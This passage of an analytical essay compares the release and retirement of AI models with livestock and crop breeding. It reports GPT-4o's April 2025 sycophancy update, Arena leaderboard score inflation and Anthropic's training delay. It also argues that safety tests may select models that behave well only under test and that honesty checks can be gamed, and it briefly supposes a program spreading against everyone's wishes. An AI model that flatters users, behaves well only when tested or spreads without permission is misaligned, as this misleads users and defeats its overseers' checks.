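The process includes a "retirement interview", a structured conversation meant to learn the model's perspective on its own retirement. Anthropic gives several reasons for this care. Retiring a model takes it away from users who value it, as the protests over OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o showed, and from researchers who are studying it. Anthropic also cites safety risks and the possible welfare of the models, though it is deeply uncertain whether Claude has experiences or interests that matter morally.

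An interview is weak evidence on that last point, since training shaped the model's answers. Mythos 5 repeatedly asked its testers not to take its self-reports at face value and to check them against its internal states. Training shaped that request too, but it's good advice. The interviews do at least leave a record of what each version said, though nobody has to act on the answers or let them affect which models have successors.

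A model version consists of a finite list of numbers, called weights, and the design of the network that uses them. If an engineer keeps a copy of the weights and loads it into compatible software ten years later, the restored network will perform the same calculation as the original.

A retired model's saved file holds everything that training produced, but an extinct breed cannot be restored so completely. Frozen semen or embryos preserve only some of the breed's genes, taken from a sample of its population, and mating reshuffles them, so each new animal has a new combination. Whatever the animals learned from one another is lost. Cloning avoids the reshuffling, but a clone still has to develop in another animal's womb and grow up in different surroundings.

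To restore a Claude model exactly as a customer remembers it, the company would also have to keep the system prompt, filters and tools that it ran with. Even then, the restored version would not repeat its old conversations word for word, because models usually choose their words partly at random. The file is also useless without chips and software that can run it, which is a problem for old computer programs of every kind.

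Exact storage also means that a model withdrawn from use can still have descendants, as long as the file exists. Anthropic could return to Opus 3 in 2030, fine-tune it and start a new branch from the weights of early 2024. A ram that dies without offspring can't have any later unless someone froze his semen.

### The delay of November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pre-training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argued that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it and the societies that govern it. The company would use the time mainly to protect the weights from theft and improve alignment, according to a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym,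 2026). Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision. The company could wait longer if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that the company had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. The company's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened. Investors evidently either did not expect the delay to cost the company much or thought the caution was worth it.

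In breeding terms, the postponement selects nothing, because no candidate existed yet and the higher standard applied to Anthropic's own security and methods. A farmer who delays mating until the fences are mended changes when the lambs are born but has not yet chosen different parents. The delay could affect what the next Claude is like only if Anthropic uses the six weeks to improve the training recipe.

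Amodei described other measures that do affect particular models. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models (the most capable ones) because its misuse filters were not good enough for them. It had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quoted both passages but treated the release pause and the six-week delay as the same step, when they are separate. A paused release holds back a model that already exists, as happened to Mythos Preview, and the company can still learn from it and build on it.

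Under the third measure, Anthropic will not use a model that advances the frontier for research on making future models more capable during the first 14 days after training it. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei called this an experiment and a small first step towards a speed limit on AI systems that build their own successors. Amodei proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days for legislation. Livestock breeders have no similar rule, since livestock do not help to design their offspring.

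The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modeled how much time these steps would gain. Its median estimate was that the pre-training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, which the group thought slightly too low. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, pointed out that the company's research continues during the delay, so training should start from a better recipe and recover most of the six weeks.

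The 14-day wait did better in the same model because it applies to every new version. If Anthropic kept the wait throughout a period of rapid self-improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These are medians of very wide distributions. The ranking of the measures seems more trustworthy than the number of days, since it follows from whether a delay happens once or recurs.

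Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, called the offer of 14-day waits inadequate. In Häggström's optimistic case, six more generations of Claude would follow once AI began improving itself, and the six waits would total 84 days. The real slowdown would probably be smaller, because Anthropic's researchers could keep using the previous model during each wait.

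A commenter on StanislavKrym's post doubted that the six-week delay was really a delay. The commenter suggested that Anthropic might just have finished pre-training one set of models and be about to use its computing power to fine-tune them, as it would have done anyway. Another commenter replied that a whistleblower would expose such a public pretence. Without a published training schedule, outsiders can't tell who is right.

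## Cereal crops: selection by farmers who had no breeding plan

Between about 9700 and 6000 BCE, wild barley and two wild wheats, emmer and einkorn, evolved in the fields of southwest Asia into crops that could no longer sow themselves. The farmers probably did not intend this. Their selection was even less deliberate than that of Darwin's owner of pointers, the standard example of unconscious selection, because he preferred some dogs to others. A farmer who reaped a field and sowed part of the grain did not need to compare the plants at all.

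### How reaping and sowing changed the ear

When wild wheat or barley ripens, the ear breaks apart at its joints and the grain falls to the ground, where it can sprout the next season. Botanists call this shattering. Mutations in two genes, BTR1 and BTR2, can toughen the joints so that ripe grain stays on the ear. In the wild this is a handicap, since grain left on a dead stalk is easy food for birds. In a farmed field it can become an advantage:

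1. Farmers wait for the field to ripen. Meanwhile the brittle ears drop some of their grain and the tough ears keep theirs.
2. Farmers cut the ears with a sickle, or pull up whole plants, and carry them home. Tough-eared plants make up a slightly larger share of this grain than they did of the field.
3. Farmers eat most of the grain and sow the rest on new ground. The next field therefore starts with more tough-eared plants.

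Small changes in method could stop this. Farmers who cut the crop green would collect the brittle ears before they broke. Farmers who beat ripe ears over a basket would gather the loosest grain and so favour the brittle plants. Sowing the same plot every year would mix the harvested grain with grain that had fallen there, most of it from brittle plants.

Wheat and barley mostly fertilise themselves, so a plant's offspring usually have the same type of ear. Let the selection coefficient, s, be the share of grain that brittle plants lose before the harvest. Each cycle then multiplies the ratio of tough to brittle plants by 1/(1 − s). The table gives the number of harvests before 99% of the plants have tough ears.

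| Grain lost by brittle plants (s) | Starting from 1 tough plant in a million | Starting from 1 in 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 27 harvests | 14 harvests |
| 10% | 175 harvests | 88 harvests |
| 1% | 1,832 harvests | 915 harvests |

### Two centuries or two millennia

In 1990 Gordon Hillman and Stuart Davies, who had run field trials with wild cereals, estimated that the change could have taken from a few decades to two centuries. For a rare mutant, that range corresponds to the first two rows of the table.

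The archaeological evidence fits the bottom row better. *Developmental plasticity under human management shaped cereal evolution prior to domestication*, a 2026 paper, reports that larger grains appear at many sites starting between 9700 and 8700 BCE, but that tough ears became dominant across the Fertile Crescent only between 7500 and 6300 BCE. If the larger grains mark the start of cultivation, the change took between 1,200 and 3,400 years. A mutant that began as one plant in a million would then have had an average s of about 0.5% to 1.5%. *A re-evaluation of the domestication bottleneck from archaeogenomic evidence* also concludes that selection on shattering and grain size was weak, comparable to natural selection. It adds that selection probably began more than ten thousand years before domesticated cereals appeared in the Near East, when people were still gathering from wild stands.

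No farmer could have noticed an advantage that small. If one plant in 100 had tough ears, an s of 1% would raise their number from 100 in every 10,000 plants to 101 by the following year. Early cutting, repeated sowing on old plots and topping up the seed from wild stands could all have kept selection this weak.

Grain size changed slowly too. Biologists measure such changes in haldanes, the number of standard deviations by which a population's average shifts per generation. Rye grains in Europe became 29% broader over 500 to 1,000 years in the first millennium BCE. *Commensal domestication pathways amongst plants* gives a slower estimate for rye of 0.0022 haldanes, about double the rate for wheat and barley. With a heritability of 0.3, the breeder's equation gives a selection differential of about 0.004 standard deviations for wheat and barley. A breeder who keeps the best quarter of a flock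 achieves a differential of 1.27 standard deviations, roughly 300 times as much. The crop rates are long-run averages, so selection could have been strong for short periods.

Some researchers doubt that domestication was slow. *When half is more than the whole* (Peleg, Abbo and Gopher, 2022) contrasts the slow account with a model in which knowledgeable people domesticated Near Eastern crops quickly, deliberately and in one area. Archaeologists have estimated the pace of domestication partly by counting shattered and unshattered pieces of ears at sites of different ages. But the wild wheat genome suggests that a single plant may produce both, so a mixed sample doesn't have to come from a field where tough-eared mutants were gradually becoming more common.

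That is a good reason to distrust the intermediate counts as a measure of how long domestication took. It casts less doubt on the late date at which tough ears became dominant, and anyone who favours a quick domestication has to explain why the new crop then took so long to prevail. Spengler, Tang and colleagues report in *Seeking consensus on the domestication concept* that most specialists have moved towards the slow account since about 2010. They warn against extending it to every crop, because many long-lived perennials may have changed in a single step, through hybridisation.

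### Bigger grain without a taste for it

Large grain looks like the obvious thing for a farmer to choose. But Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025), in *A universally applicable definition for domestication*, cite an analysis of ancient grain measurements that found no link with selection for yield. The analysis instead attributed larger grain to competition among seedlings. A bigger grain holds more food for the young plant, so in a densely sown field its seedling can get ahead of its neighbours and shade them. It then contributes more grain to the harvest, even if the farmer never looks at the size of a grain. (Robin Allaby worked on both the analysis and the 2025 paper, so the second is not independent support for the first.)

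People created the crowded field, but no one chose which seedlings would outcompete the others. By the definitions used here, that competition was blind selection, even though it took place on a farm and the farmers benefited.

Deliberate selection may have come later. Once every ear in a population is tough, selection can't make that trait more common, but it can still increase grain size. *Millets, dogs, pigs and permanent settlement* describes such an increase in two Chinese millets between 4000 and 2000 BCE and includes deliberate selection as a possible cause. Grain size may therefore have increased for different reasons at different times.

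A trait can be useful without anyone having intended it. Lord and colleagues make the same point about chickens. The birds' wild ancestors came to human settlements for the rice, and people did not start eating them regularly until more than 500 years later. Likewise, if a new version of an AI model explains its answers unusually clearly, its developers may have chosen it for that, or clear explanation may have helped it succeed on a test of something else.

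### What counts as domestication

Biologists and archaeologists agree that wheat is domesticated but disagree about why it counts as domesticated. Many use human control as the criterion. They call an animal domestic if people control its feeding, protection and breeding, and a plant domestic if people have to cultivate and propagate it. By this criterion, AI models that only their developer can copy are more thoroughly domesticated than any farm animal, though models with public weights meet it less well.

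Lord and colleagues define domestication as the evolution of a nonhuman population in response to an environment that people create. A population is domestic once it cannot sustain itself anywhere else. They reject human control as a criterion, partly because most of the world's dogs live outside it. The population also need not be useful or wanted, so house sparrows and, probably, bed bugs qualify, but horses don't, because free-living herds survive without people.

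AI models are hard to place on this scale. They cannot run without chips and electricity, which seems to make them domestic. But Lord and colleagues exclude captive populations that cannot sustain themselves from the scale. Their example is the broiler chicken, which breeders have selected so strongly for growth that it reproduces poorly unless people manage its feed. A model that makes no copies when left alone resembles the broiler, but it also resembles maize, which they count as domestic even though it needs people to sow it. The answer for AI depends on whether the engineer who copies a model counts as part of its environment or as its keeper, and their definition doesn't settle that.

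A program that spread through data centres against everyone's wishes would be easier to classify as domestic because, like a bed bug, it would sustain itself only in a human-made environment. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, would call the same program feral because it would reproduce without human supervision.

Spengler and colleagues compared dozens of published definitions of domestication and kept only two of their common requirements, that the change be heritable and that it happen across a population. They define domestication as any such change in observable traits that results from interactions with humans. A series of AI models could qualify if later versions inherit traits from earlier ones. Further training of a single model would not qualify, because they exclude changes within a lifetime, such as taming and conditioning. This boundary, which is clear for a dog, is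 blurred for a model because its successor can start from the trained weights.

The drawback of this definition is its breadth, since it also covers garden weeds, birds at a feeder and human beings. Kosovsky and colleagues objected in 2026 that it erases the difference between domesticated species and those that merely live alongside people. Spengler and Oliveira (2026), in *Response to: Towards a universal definition of 'domestication'*, considered this largely correct but not a problem.

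They were more critical of Lord and colleagues' definition, under which an animal's status can change while the animal stays the same. As a child, Spengler often saw cats deep in the forests of upstate New York, but they became rare there after coyotes returned. Under this definition, the coyotes could have made the cats domestic. Lord and colleagues accept that a change of surroundings can change an animal's status. A program's status could change very quickly if someone built a service where it could buy its own computing time.

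All these authors wrote about organisms. The older criterion of control is a poor guide to how wheat evolved, but it is probably the most useful of the three for AI, because the dispute over AI is largely about who decides which systems get copied.

### Weeds that passed for rice

Farmers have also changed plants they were trying to kill. Barnyard grass, a common weed of rice paddies, usually sprawls along the ground and often has red stems. But some strains grow upright and have green stems, like rice, as WashU's *Hiding in plain sight* describes. Biologists call this Vavilovian mimicry, after the Russian botanist Nikolai Vavilov.

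The strains probably arose because Asian rice farmers traditionally weeded by hand. Kenneth Olsen, a biologist who worked on the genetics of the weed, told Sustainability Times that farmers easily detect and remove any weed that sticks out, and that hundreds of generations of such weeding favoured the mimics. The plants that farmers overlooked shed their seed into the paddy and supplied the next year's weeds. By choosing which plants would not reproduce, the farmers slowly made weeding harder.

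In 2019 Fan Longjiang's team at Zhejiang University tested this explanation on the genomes of 328 barnyard grass plants. The team sorted the plants into mimics, non-mimics and a mixed group. The mimics had split from the non-mimics about 1,000 years ago, during the Song dynasty, when China's economic centre moved to the Yangtze basin and rice replaced wheat as the staple grain. They also had less genetic diversity, as one would expect if few of their ancestors had survived the weeding. The team found signs of selection in regions containing 87 genes that probably affect the plant's shape. One of these, LAZY1, controls the angle at which side shoots grow.

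The loss of diversity is weak evidence of selection, because it could also have happened if only a few plants colonised the paddies. Such a bottleneck can produce false signs of selection elsewhere in the genome. The evidence from LAZY1 is stronger, because this gene controls one of the traits that make the mimics look like rice.

Spengler and colleagues think these weeds adapted to farming in essentially the same way as crops did, even though farmers didn't want them. Rye and oats probably began as weeds in other crops, and according to *Genomic insights into the evolution of Echinochloa species*, people have domesticated at least two relatives of barnyard grass as millets.

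### Judging by outward behaviour

The weeds matter for the debate over *Evolvable AI*. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) argues that breeding AI can go wrong even when humans control it. As the systems become more complex, people will have to judge them by what they do, without understanding how they work, and this limits testing for rare catastrophic failures. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry agrees that this is probably true and "not without risk", but replies that breeders have always worked this way. For millennia they selected dogs by their outward traits and knew nothing about genetics or embryology.

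Wheat supports Boudry, since early farmers got a dependable crop without knowing about the gene BTR1. But harvesting selected for almost exactly what they needed, which was grain that stayed on the ear until they could collect it, and a plant could not be selected for only appearing to keep its grain.

Rice farmers also judged plants by their outward traits, and in doing so they selected for a weed that was harder to remove. They wanted to get rid of barnyard grass, but they had to judge by whether a plant looked like rice. Some barnyard grass looks like rice as a seedling, and the mimics that escape weeding then can compete with the crop for the rest of the season.

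AI developers use both kinds of test. A coding test that runs the model's program and checks the result measures something close to what the customer wants. A safety test is more like weeding, because developers watch how a model behaves in some situations to predict how it will behave in others. When they discard every candidate that misbehaves in the test, they keep those that behave well everywhere and any that behave well only in situations like those in the test.

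The problem is less serious with AI models than with weeds in one respect. Barnyard grass sows itself, so every plant a farmer misses adds to next year's weeds. A model that makes no copies of itself spreads only if people copy it, and a developer who discovers the mistake can withdraw the model if its weights are not public.

Developers can examine a model's internal calculations as well as its answers, just as a careful weeder can check for the ligule, a small flap where a rice leaf meets the stem, which barnyard grass lacks. But if farmers began to weed by the ligule, they would favour any barnyard grass that had something like one. A developer who selects models by an internal sign of honesty likewise risks favouring models that show the sign without being honest. Developers would do better to keep some checks out of the selection and use them only to audit the result.

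Boudry's reply is weakest on rare failures. If a model does something disastrous once in every million conversations, a test of 10,000 conversations would have only a 1% chance of revealing it. But if the model has a million conversations a day, the failure would happen about once a day. Dog breeders missed rare faults too, but a fault in one dog was not reproduced in millions of exact copies.

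## GPT-4o: models selected because people like them

Some of the tests companies use to choose which AI model to release measure only whether people like its answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could work with text, images and sound, is a well-documented example of the effects of such tests. It came out on 13 May 2024 and was the default model in ChatGPT for 451 days. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, calculates that no model since ChatGPT's original one has been the default for as long. Users' approval helped push GPT-4o towards flattery in April 2025. OpenAI removed the model that August but brought it back because users protested.

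### The update that flattered people

OpenAI often revises a model while keeping its name. By early May 2025 it had given GPT-4o five major updates to its personality and helpfulness, each with a new round of fine-tuning. The update it rolled out on 24 and 25 April made the model praise people too much, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions, behaviour that researchers call sycophancy.

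By Sunday 27 April OpenAI's staff could see the problem. They changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the matter.

OpenAI published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. ChatGPT users can click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down under an answer, and the April update used those clicks as an extra reward signal in reinforcement learning. People sometimes approve of an answer because it agrees with them, so the new signal probably favoured agreement. OpenAI believes the update as a whole also weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Other changes, such as better use of what ChatGPT remembered about each user, may have contributed. Each change had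 looked like an improvement when OpenAI tested it alone.

OpenAI had several chances to notice the model's sycophancy. The new version did well on the company's standard tests, and the small number of users who got it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert staff who chatted with the model thought it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. The company gave the users' approval more weight than the staff's unease, and later said this was "the wrong call".

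OpenAI's account is candid, but it is an early assessment of the company's own mistake. OpenAI has not published a comparison of the update with and without the training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery came from those ratings.

### Removal, return and retirement

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT the same day. More than 700 million people were using ChatGPT by then, according to Storyboard18's *'We hear you'* (2025). In a question session on Reddit, several users told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that GPT-5 felt "dumber" and asked for the old model back. Some of the trouble was technical, because GPT-5's router, a program that decides which of several models answers each question, broke down for part of the first day. Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user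 backlash against OpenAI*, traced the protest to the router.

Altman gave way the next day. According to a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, subscribers to the $20-a-month Plus plan could keep GPT-4o, and OpenAI would "watch usage" to decide how long to offer older models. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025) describes a fuller return, which Altman announced on 12 August. VentureBeat reported that all paying users would have GPT-4o in their menu again, and that Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

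On 29 January, OpenAI (2026) gave users 15 days' notice that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. Its reason was that most people had moved to GPT-5.2 and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. If ChatGPT still had around 700 million users, that would be 700,000 people. Campaigners objected that the figure was bound to be low because free users couldn't choose GPT-4o and ChatGPT kept switching paying users to GPT-5, according to 量子位's Chinese news report *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026). The objection is fair, but the share is still small among users who had the choice. If one user in twenty paid (an invented figure), 0.1% of all users would be 2% of that group.

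OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in stages. Business and university customers could use it inside customised chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Programmers could still reach it through the API, which lets other software use OpenAI's models. OpenAI plans to shut down the last general-purpose GPT-4o versions in the API on 14 January 2027.

By October 2026 a petition to keep GPT-4o had 23,930 signatures. In February about thirty supporters had held a vigil outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco, with hundreds of paper cranes. According to 量子位, the campaign's demands had shrunk from restoring GPT-4o to publishing its weights, and finally to promising not to delete them. OpenAI had not responded.

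### How approval becomes selection

Users' approval affected GPT-4o both in training and in selection. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were part of training, since they changed the weights of a single model. The A/B test was closer to breeding, because users' reactions helped OpenAI decide whether to copy the old version or the new one for hundreds of millions of people. OpenAI's staff reversed that choice three days after the rollout.

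Testing whether users approve of a model is a poor check when the model has already learned to win their approval. The expert testers were more useful because they judged something other than approval, but OpenAI gave their opinion too little weight.

OpenAI also had a written standard, the Model Spec, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. Choosing versions by that standard would have been methodical selection. The users in the A/B test reacted to the answers they got without any such standard, and presumably none of them wanted to turn ChatGPT into a flatterer. Their part in the decision is a good example of unconscious selection, and for a few days it outweighed the Model Spec.

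How much people like a model can also influence its successors. OpenAI says complaints about the loss of GPT-4o "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which have improved personalities, better support for creative work, and settings for warmth and enthusiasm.

But a later model can write like GPT-4o without being descended from it. OpenAI has not disclosed whether the weights of GPT-5.1 or GPT-5.2 come from GPT-4o's. It could have trained a different model to write similarly, passing on GPT-4o's style but not its weights, as a pigeon fancier who lost a strain might recreate its look from other birds. Close relatives of GPT-4o also stayed in service when OpenAI retired the text model, because ChatGPT's voice and image features used a similar base model and did not change.

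### Whether people prefer flattery

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured how often 11 models told people that they had acted well. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all 2,000 writers to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. One of the models was a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, so sycophancy was already common before the April update.

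The researchers then ran two experiments on how such answers affect people. In one, 804 participants read a post about one of four quarrels and imagined they had written it. Half read GPT-4o's answer that they were in the right, and the others read a version rewritten to disagree. In the other, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the person's actions as either reasonable or unjustified.

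The table shows how people who got the agreeing answers differed from those who got the disagreeing ones.

| Measure | Imagined quarrel | Own conflict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Belief that they were in the right | 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | 28% lower | 10% lower |
| Rating of the answer's quality | 9% higher | 9% higher |
| Trust in the AI's competence | 6% higher | 8% higher |
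| Intention to use the AI again for similar questions | 13% higher | 13% higher |

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published a later version under the same title in *Science*, with three experiments and 2,405 participants. They report that the models endorsed what users did 49% more often than human advisers did.

These experiments are good evidence that people like an AI to agree with them, but they don't show that people prefer flattery to a balanced answer. The alternative was an AI that told participants they were wrong, and in the live chats it had instructions to treat their behaviour as morally unacceptable. Some of the difference in willingness to apologise may therefore come from the critical chatbot persuading people to apologise. Participants filled in the questionnaire straight afterwards, so nobody knows whether they later apologised or went back to the AI.

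Participants described the agreeing chatbot as objective or fair about as often as they did the critical one, so they probably could not have corrected their ratings for flattery. In the first experiment, the chatbot's agreement affected whether people thought they were in the right, but a friendlier style made no difference. A company could in principle keep the warmth that GPT-4o's users valued without the flattery, though training for warmth may have side effects.

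The preference in quality ratings was only about half a point on a seven-point scale. But a company that collects many ratings can act on very small preferences. Suppose users shown two answers side by side choose the more flattering one 52% of the time, and the company collects 10,000 choices. The flattering version would win about 5,200 of them, give or take 50. The plainer version would come out ahead in only about one in 30,000 such tests. If the company selects models this way at every update, they will become steadily more flattering, although hardly any users would notice the difference between one version and the next.

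### The best of 27 variants

Companies can also let the public compare their candidates. On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors type a request, get answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores that, like chess ratings, account for the strength of each opponent.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the site let some companies test many unnamed variants and publish a score only for the one they preferred. Meta had 27 variants on the site in March 2025, just before it released its Llama 4 models. Google had 10 between January and March. The researchers found no unnamed variants from academic laboratories.

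The highest of many scores is usually too high, because each score depends partly on luck in who voted and what they asked. Suppose this luck is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 points, which roughly matches the site's published margins of error. If a company submits several variants of exactly the same quality, the best score will on average exceed the true quality by 5.6 points with 2 variants, 15.4 with 10 and 20 with 27.

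Real variants do differ in quality. If quality also has a standard deviation of 10 points, the scores have a standard deviation of √(10² + 10²), or 14.1. Half of their variance comes from quality, so on average half of the winner's lead reflects higher quality.

| Variants tested | Winner's lead if all are equally good | Winner's lead if quality varies too | Part of that lead that is real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
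| 2 | 6 points | 8 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 15 points | 22 points | 11 points |
| 27 | 20 points | 28 points | 14 points |

This is the same effect as with the hens, whose daughters inherited only three of their parents' ten extra eggs. A company that copies the winning weights keeps all of the model's quality, but not the part of its score that came from lucky votes.

Singh and colleagues tested this on the real site by submitting two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. The paper also includes a simulation, but it gives the gain as about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 from 20 in another. These figures conflict, because the best score can't fall as the number of variants rises, so the real submissions are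 better evidence.

Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes with Meta and Google and had also submitted models to the site, and they disclosed this. The researchers could not see the scores of Meta's private variants, so they showed how much a company could gain from the practice but not how much Meta gained.

Arena, which runs the site, replied that all companies may test several variants and that the bias quickly disappears as new votes come in. It said that if a company had tested more than 10 variants at once, it would mark the score as provisional until it had 2,000 fresh votes. According to The Decoder, the operators also argued that it is a good thing if testing helps models fit "millions of people's preferences".

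Fresh votes solve the problem of luck. In the example with 27 variants, they would cut the winner's lead from 28 points to about 14. But those 14 points measure only what voters like, which may not be what they need from a model. Meta's Maverick, one of the Llama 4 models, reached second place on the site, yet many users thought it worse than models ranked below it. One possible reason, reported in *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, is that Meta had entered a version "optimized for conversationality" that differed from the one people could use.

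Singh and colleagues also found that training a model on the site's data makes it better at pleasing the site's voters. When they raised the share of this data in fine-tuning from 0 to 70%, the model's win rate on a test built from the same kind of requests rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it gained little on other tasks.

### Whether AI domesticates people

Reverse domestication is the claim that the things people select for their appeal come to shape those people's habits. The American journalist Michael Pollan made this claim about plants in *The Botany of Desire* (2001). Apples, tulips, cannabis and potatoes spread around the world because they satisfied people's desires for sweetness, beauty, intoxication and control. He argued that one could therefore describe the plants as having put people to work. Müller and colleagues apply the idea to AI, and ask who was controlling whom when people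 bred sugar beet for more sugar or cannabis for more THC, its main intoxicant.

Boudry, who quotes that question, thinks such talk is "redundant and misleading". It is simpler to say that people bred poodles because they liked fluffy dogs than to say that poodle genes manipulate people's fondness for cute animals. If AI manipulates people only in this sense, Boudry argues, the danger is the familiar one of addictive products. Tobacco companies, for example, made cigarettes as appealing as they could to increase their own profits.

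Boudry is right about poodles, because people's liking for fluffy dogs is enough to explain the breed as long as that liking stays the same. If using a product changes what people want, their original preferences no longer explain the whole outcome, and the explanation must also include how people changed. It can do so without attributing any purpose to a beet or a chatbot. The important questions are how much people change and whether the change affects which models a company keeps. These are separate from the question of whether human taste shapes models, and each requires different evidence.

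Strong evidence shows that human taste shapes models. OpenAI trained GPT-4o partly on its users' ratings and released the April update because users liked it. The experiments and the voting site both show which kinds of answers people reward. Boudry also accepts this, writing that the pressure on companies to please people has made AI systems obedient and even sycophantic.

It is less clear how far people's habits have changed in response. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues show a causal effect, but only on people's intentions, measured a few minutes later. The evidence for longer periods is mostly what people who missed GPT-4o said about it. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English-language posts from nine days in August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to the model and 13% described depending on it for work. One person had used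 it as a partner in a creative business and called its sudden removal a huge blow.

Wu collected 61,846 posts on X from August 2025 to March 2026. Of the 22,879 that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, and 11% mentioned personal support or a shared history. (Wu used another OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, to sort them.)

All these people had chosen to post under a campaign hashtag, so the percentages describe campaigners rather than ChatGPT's users in general. Lai's posts also came from only 381 accounts. OpenAI observed in May 2025 that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, but it gave no figures, and better models or new users could explain the rise. A convincing study would randomly assign people to a warm or a plain model for several months and measure how they seek advice and which model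 they prefer.

The third claim is that changes in people affect which models survive. *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, a 2026 paper on GPT models, reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) argues that emotional attachment makes people resist a replacement. GPT-4o's return in August 2025 is the best example so far. OpenAI restored the model shortly after first removing it, kept it in ChatGPT until 190 days after that removal, and built some of what users missed into later models. Lo and Zhao have modelled people who restore an AI that helped them.

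But people could have protested without having changed. Customers often object when a company takes away something they've paid for, and 29% of the posts that gave reasons in Wu's collection appealed to users' rights or fair treatment. The effect was also temporary, since OpenAI retired GPT-4o six months later despite a larger wave of protest. OpenAI also selects partly against attachment. According to Wu, it listed a reduction in unhealthy emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o.

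Researchers could test whether habit or ordinary taste was behind the protests by showing unlabelled answers from GPT-4o and a later model to long-time GPT-4o users and to people who had never used it. If both groups liked GPT-4o's answers equally, Boudry's simpler explanation would be enough. If only the long-time users preferred them, that would suggest using the model had changed their taste, although people who already liked its style may also have used it for longer. Outsiders can run this test through the API only until 14 January 2027, and they would have to use a version from 2024, because OpenAI never offered a permanent copy of the later GPT-4o that most campaigners remember.

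## Laying hens selected by the cage: choosing groups instead of individuals

The people who rated GPT-4o judged one model's answers at a time. Commercial egg breeders have often judged hens the same way, keeping each bird in her own cage to count her eggs. But hens on farms live in groups, where they peck out one another's feathers and sometimes kill and eat a cage mate. In 1982 William Muir, a geneticist at Purdue University, began selecting hens by the cage instead, keeping or rejecting all the birds in each cage together.

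### Muir's experiment

In *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, Muir (1996) used White Leghorns, an egg-laying breed. He housed each sire family (the daughters of one cockerel) as a group in a nine-bird cage and bred only from the families whose cages did best. He left the beaks whole, although farmers commonly trim them to limit pecking. He also kept an unselected control line, housed one hen to a cage, with about as many breeding birds as the selected line.

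| Measure, selected line | Generation 2 | Generation 6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hens that died within the year | 68% | 8.8% |
| Average days survived | 169 | 348 |
| Eggs per living hen per day | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Eggs per hen placed in the cage | 91 | 237 |

In generation 6, 9.1% of the control hens died, so the selected hens survived in shared cages about as well as unselected hens that had no cage mates to attack them. Most of the extra eggs came from hens living longer. A hen that survived 348 days at the old laying rate would have laid about 181 eggs, while one with the higher laying rate and the old survival would have laid only 115. Most of the gain in survival came by the third generation.

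The table compares hens from different years, and the control line lived in different cages. Both differences matter because deaths from pecking depend heavily on surroundings. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare* (Ellen, Rodenburg and colleagues, 2014) reports a 20% difference in survival between birds of the same generation at two locations.

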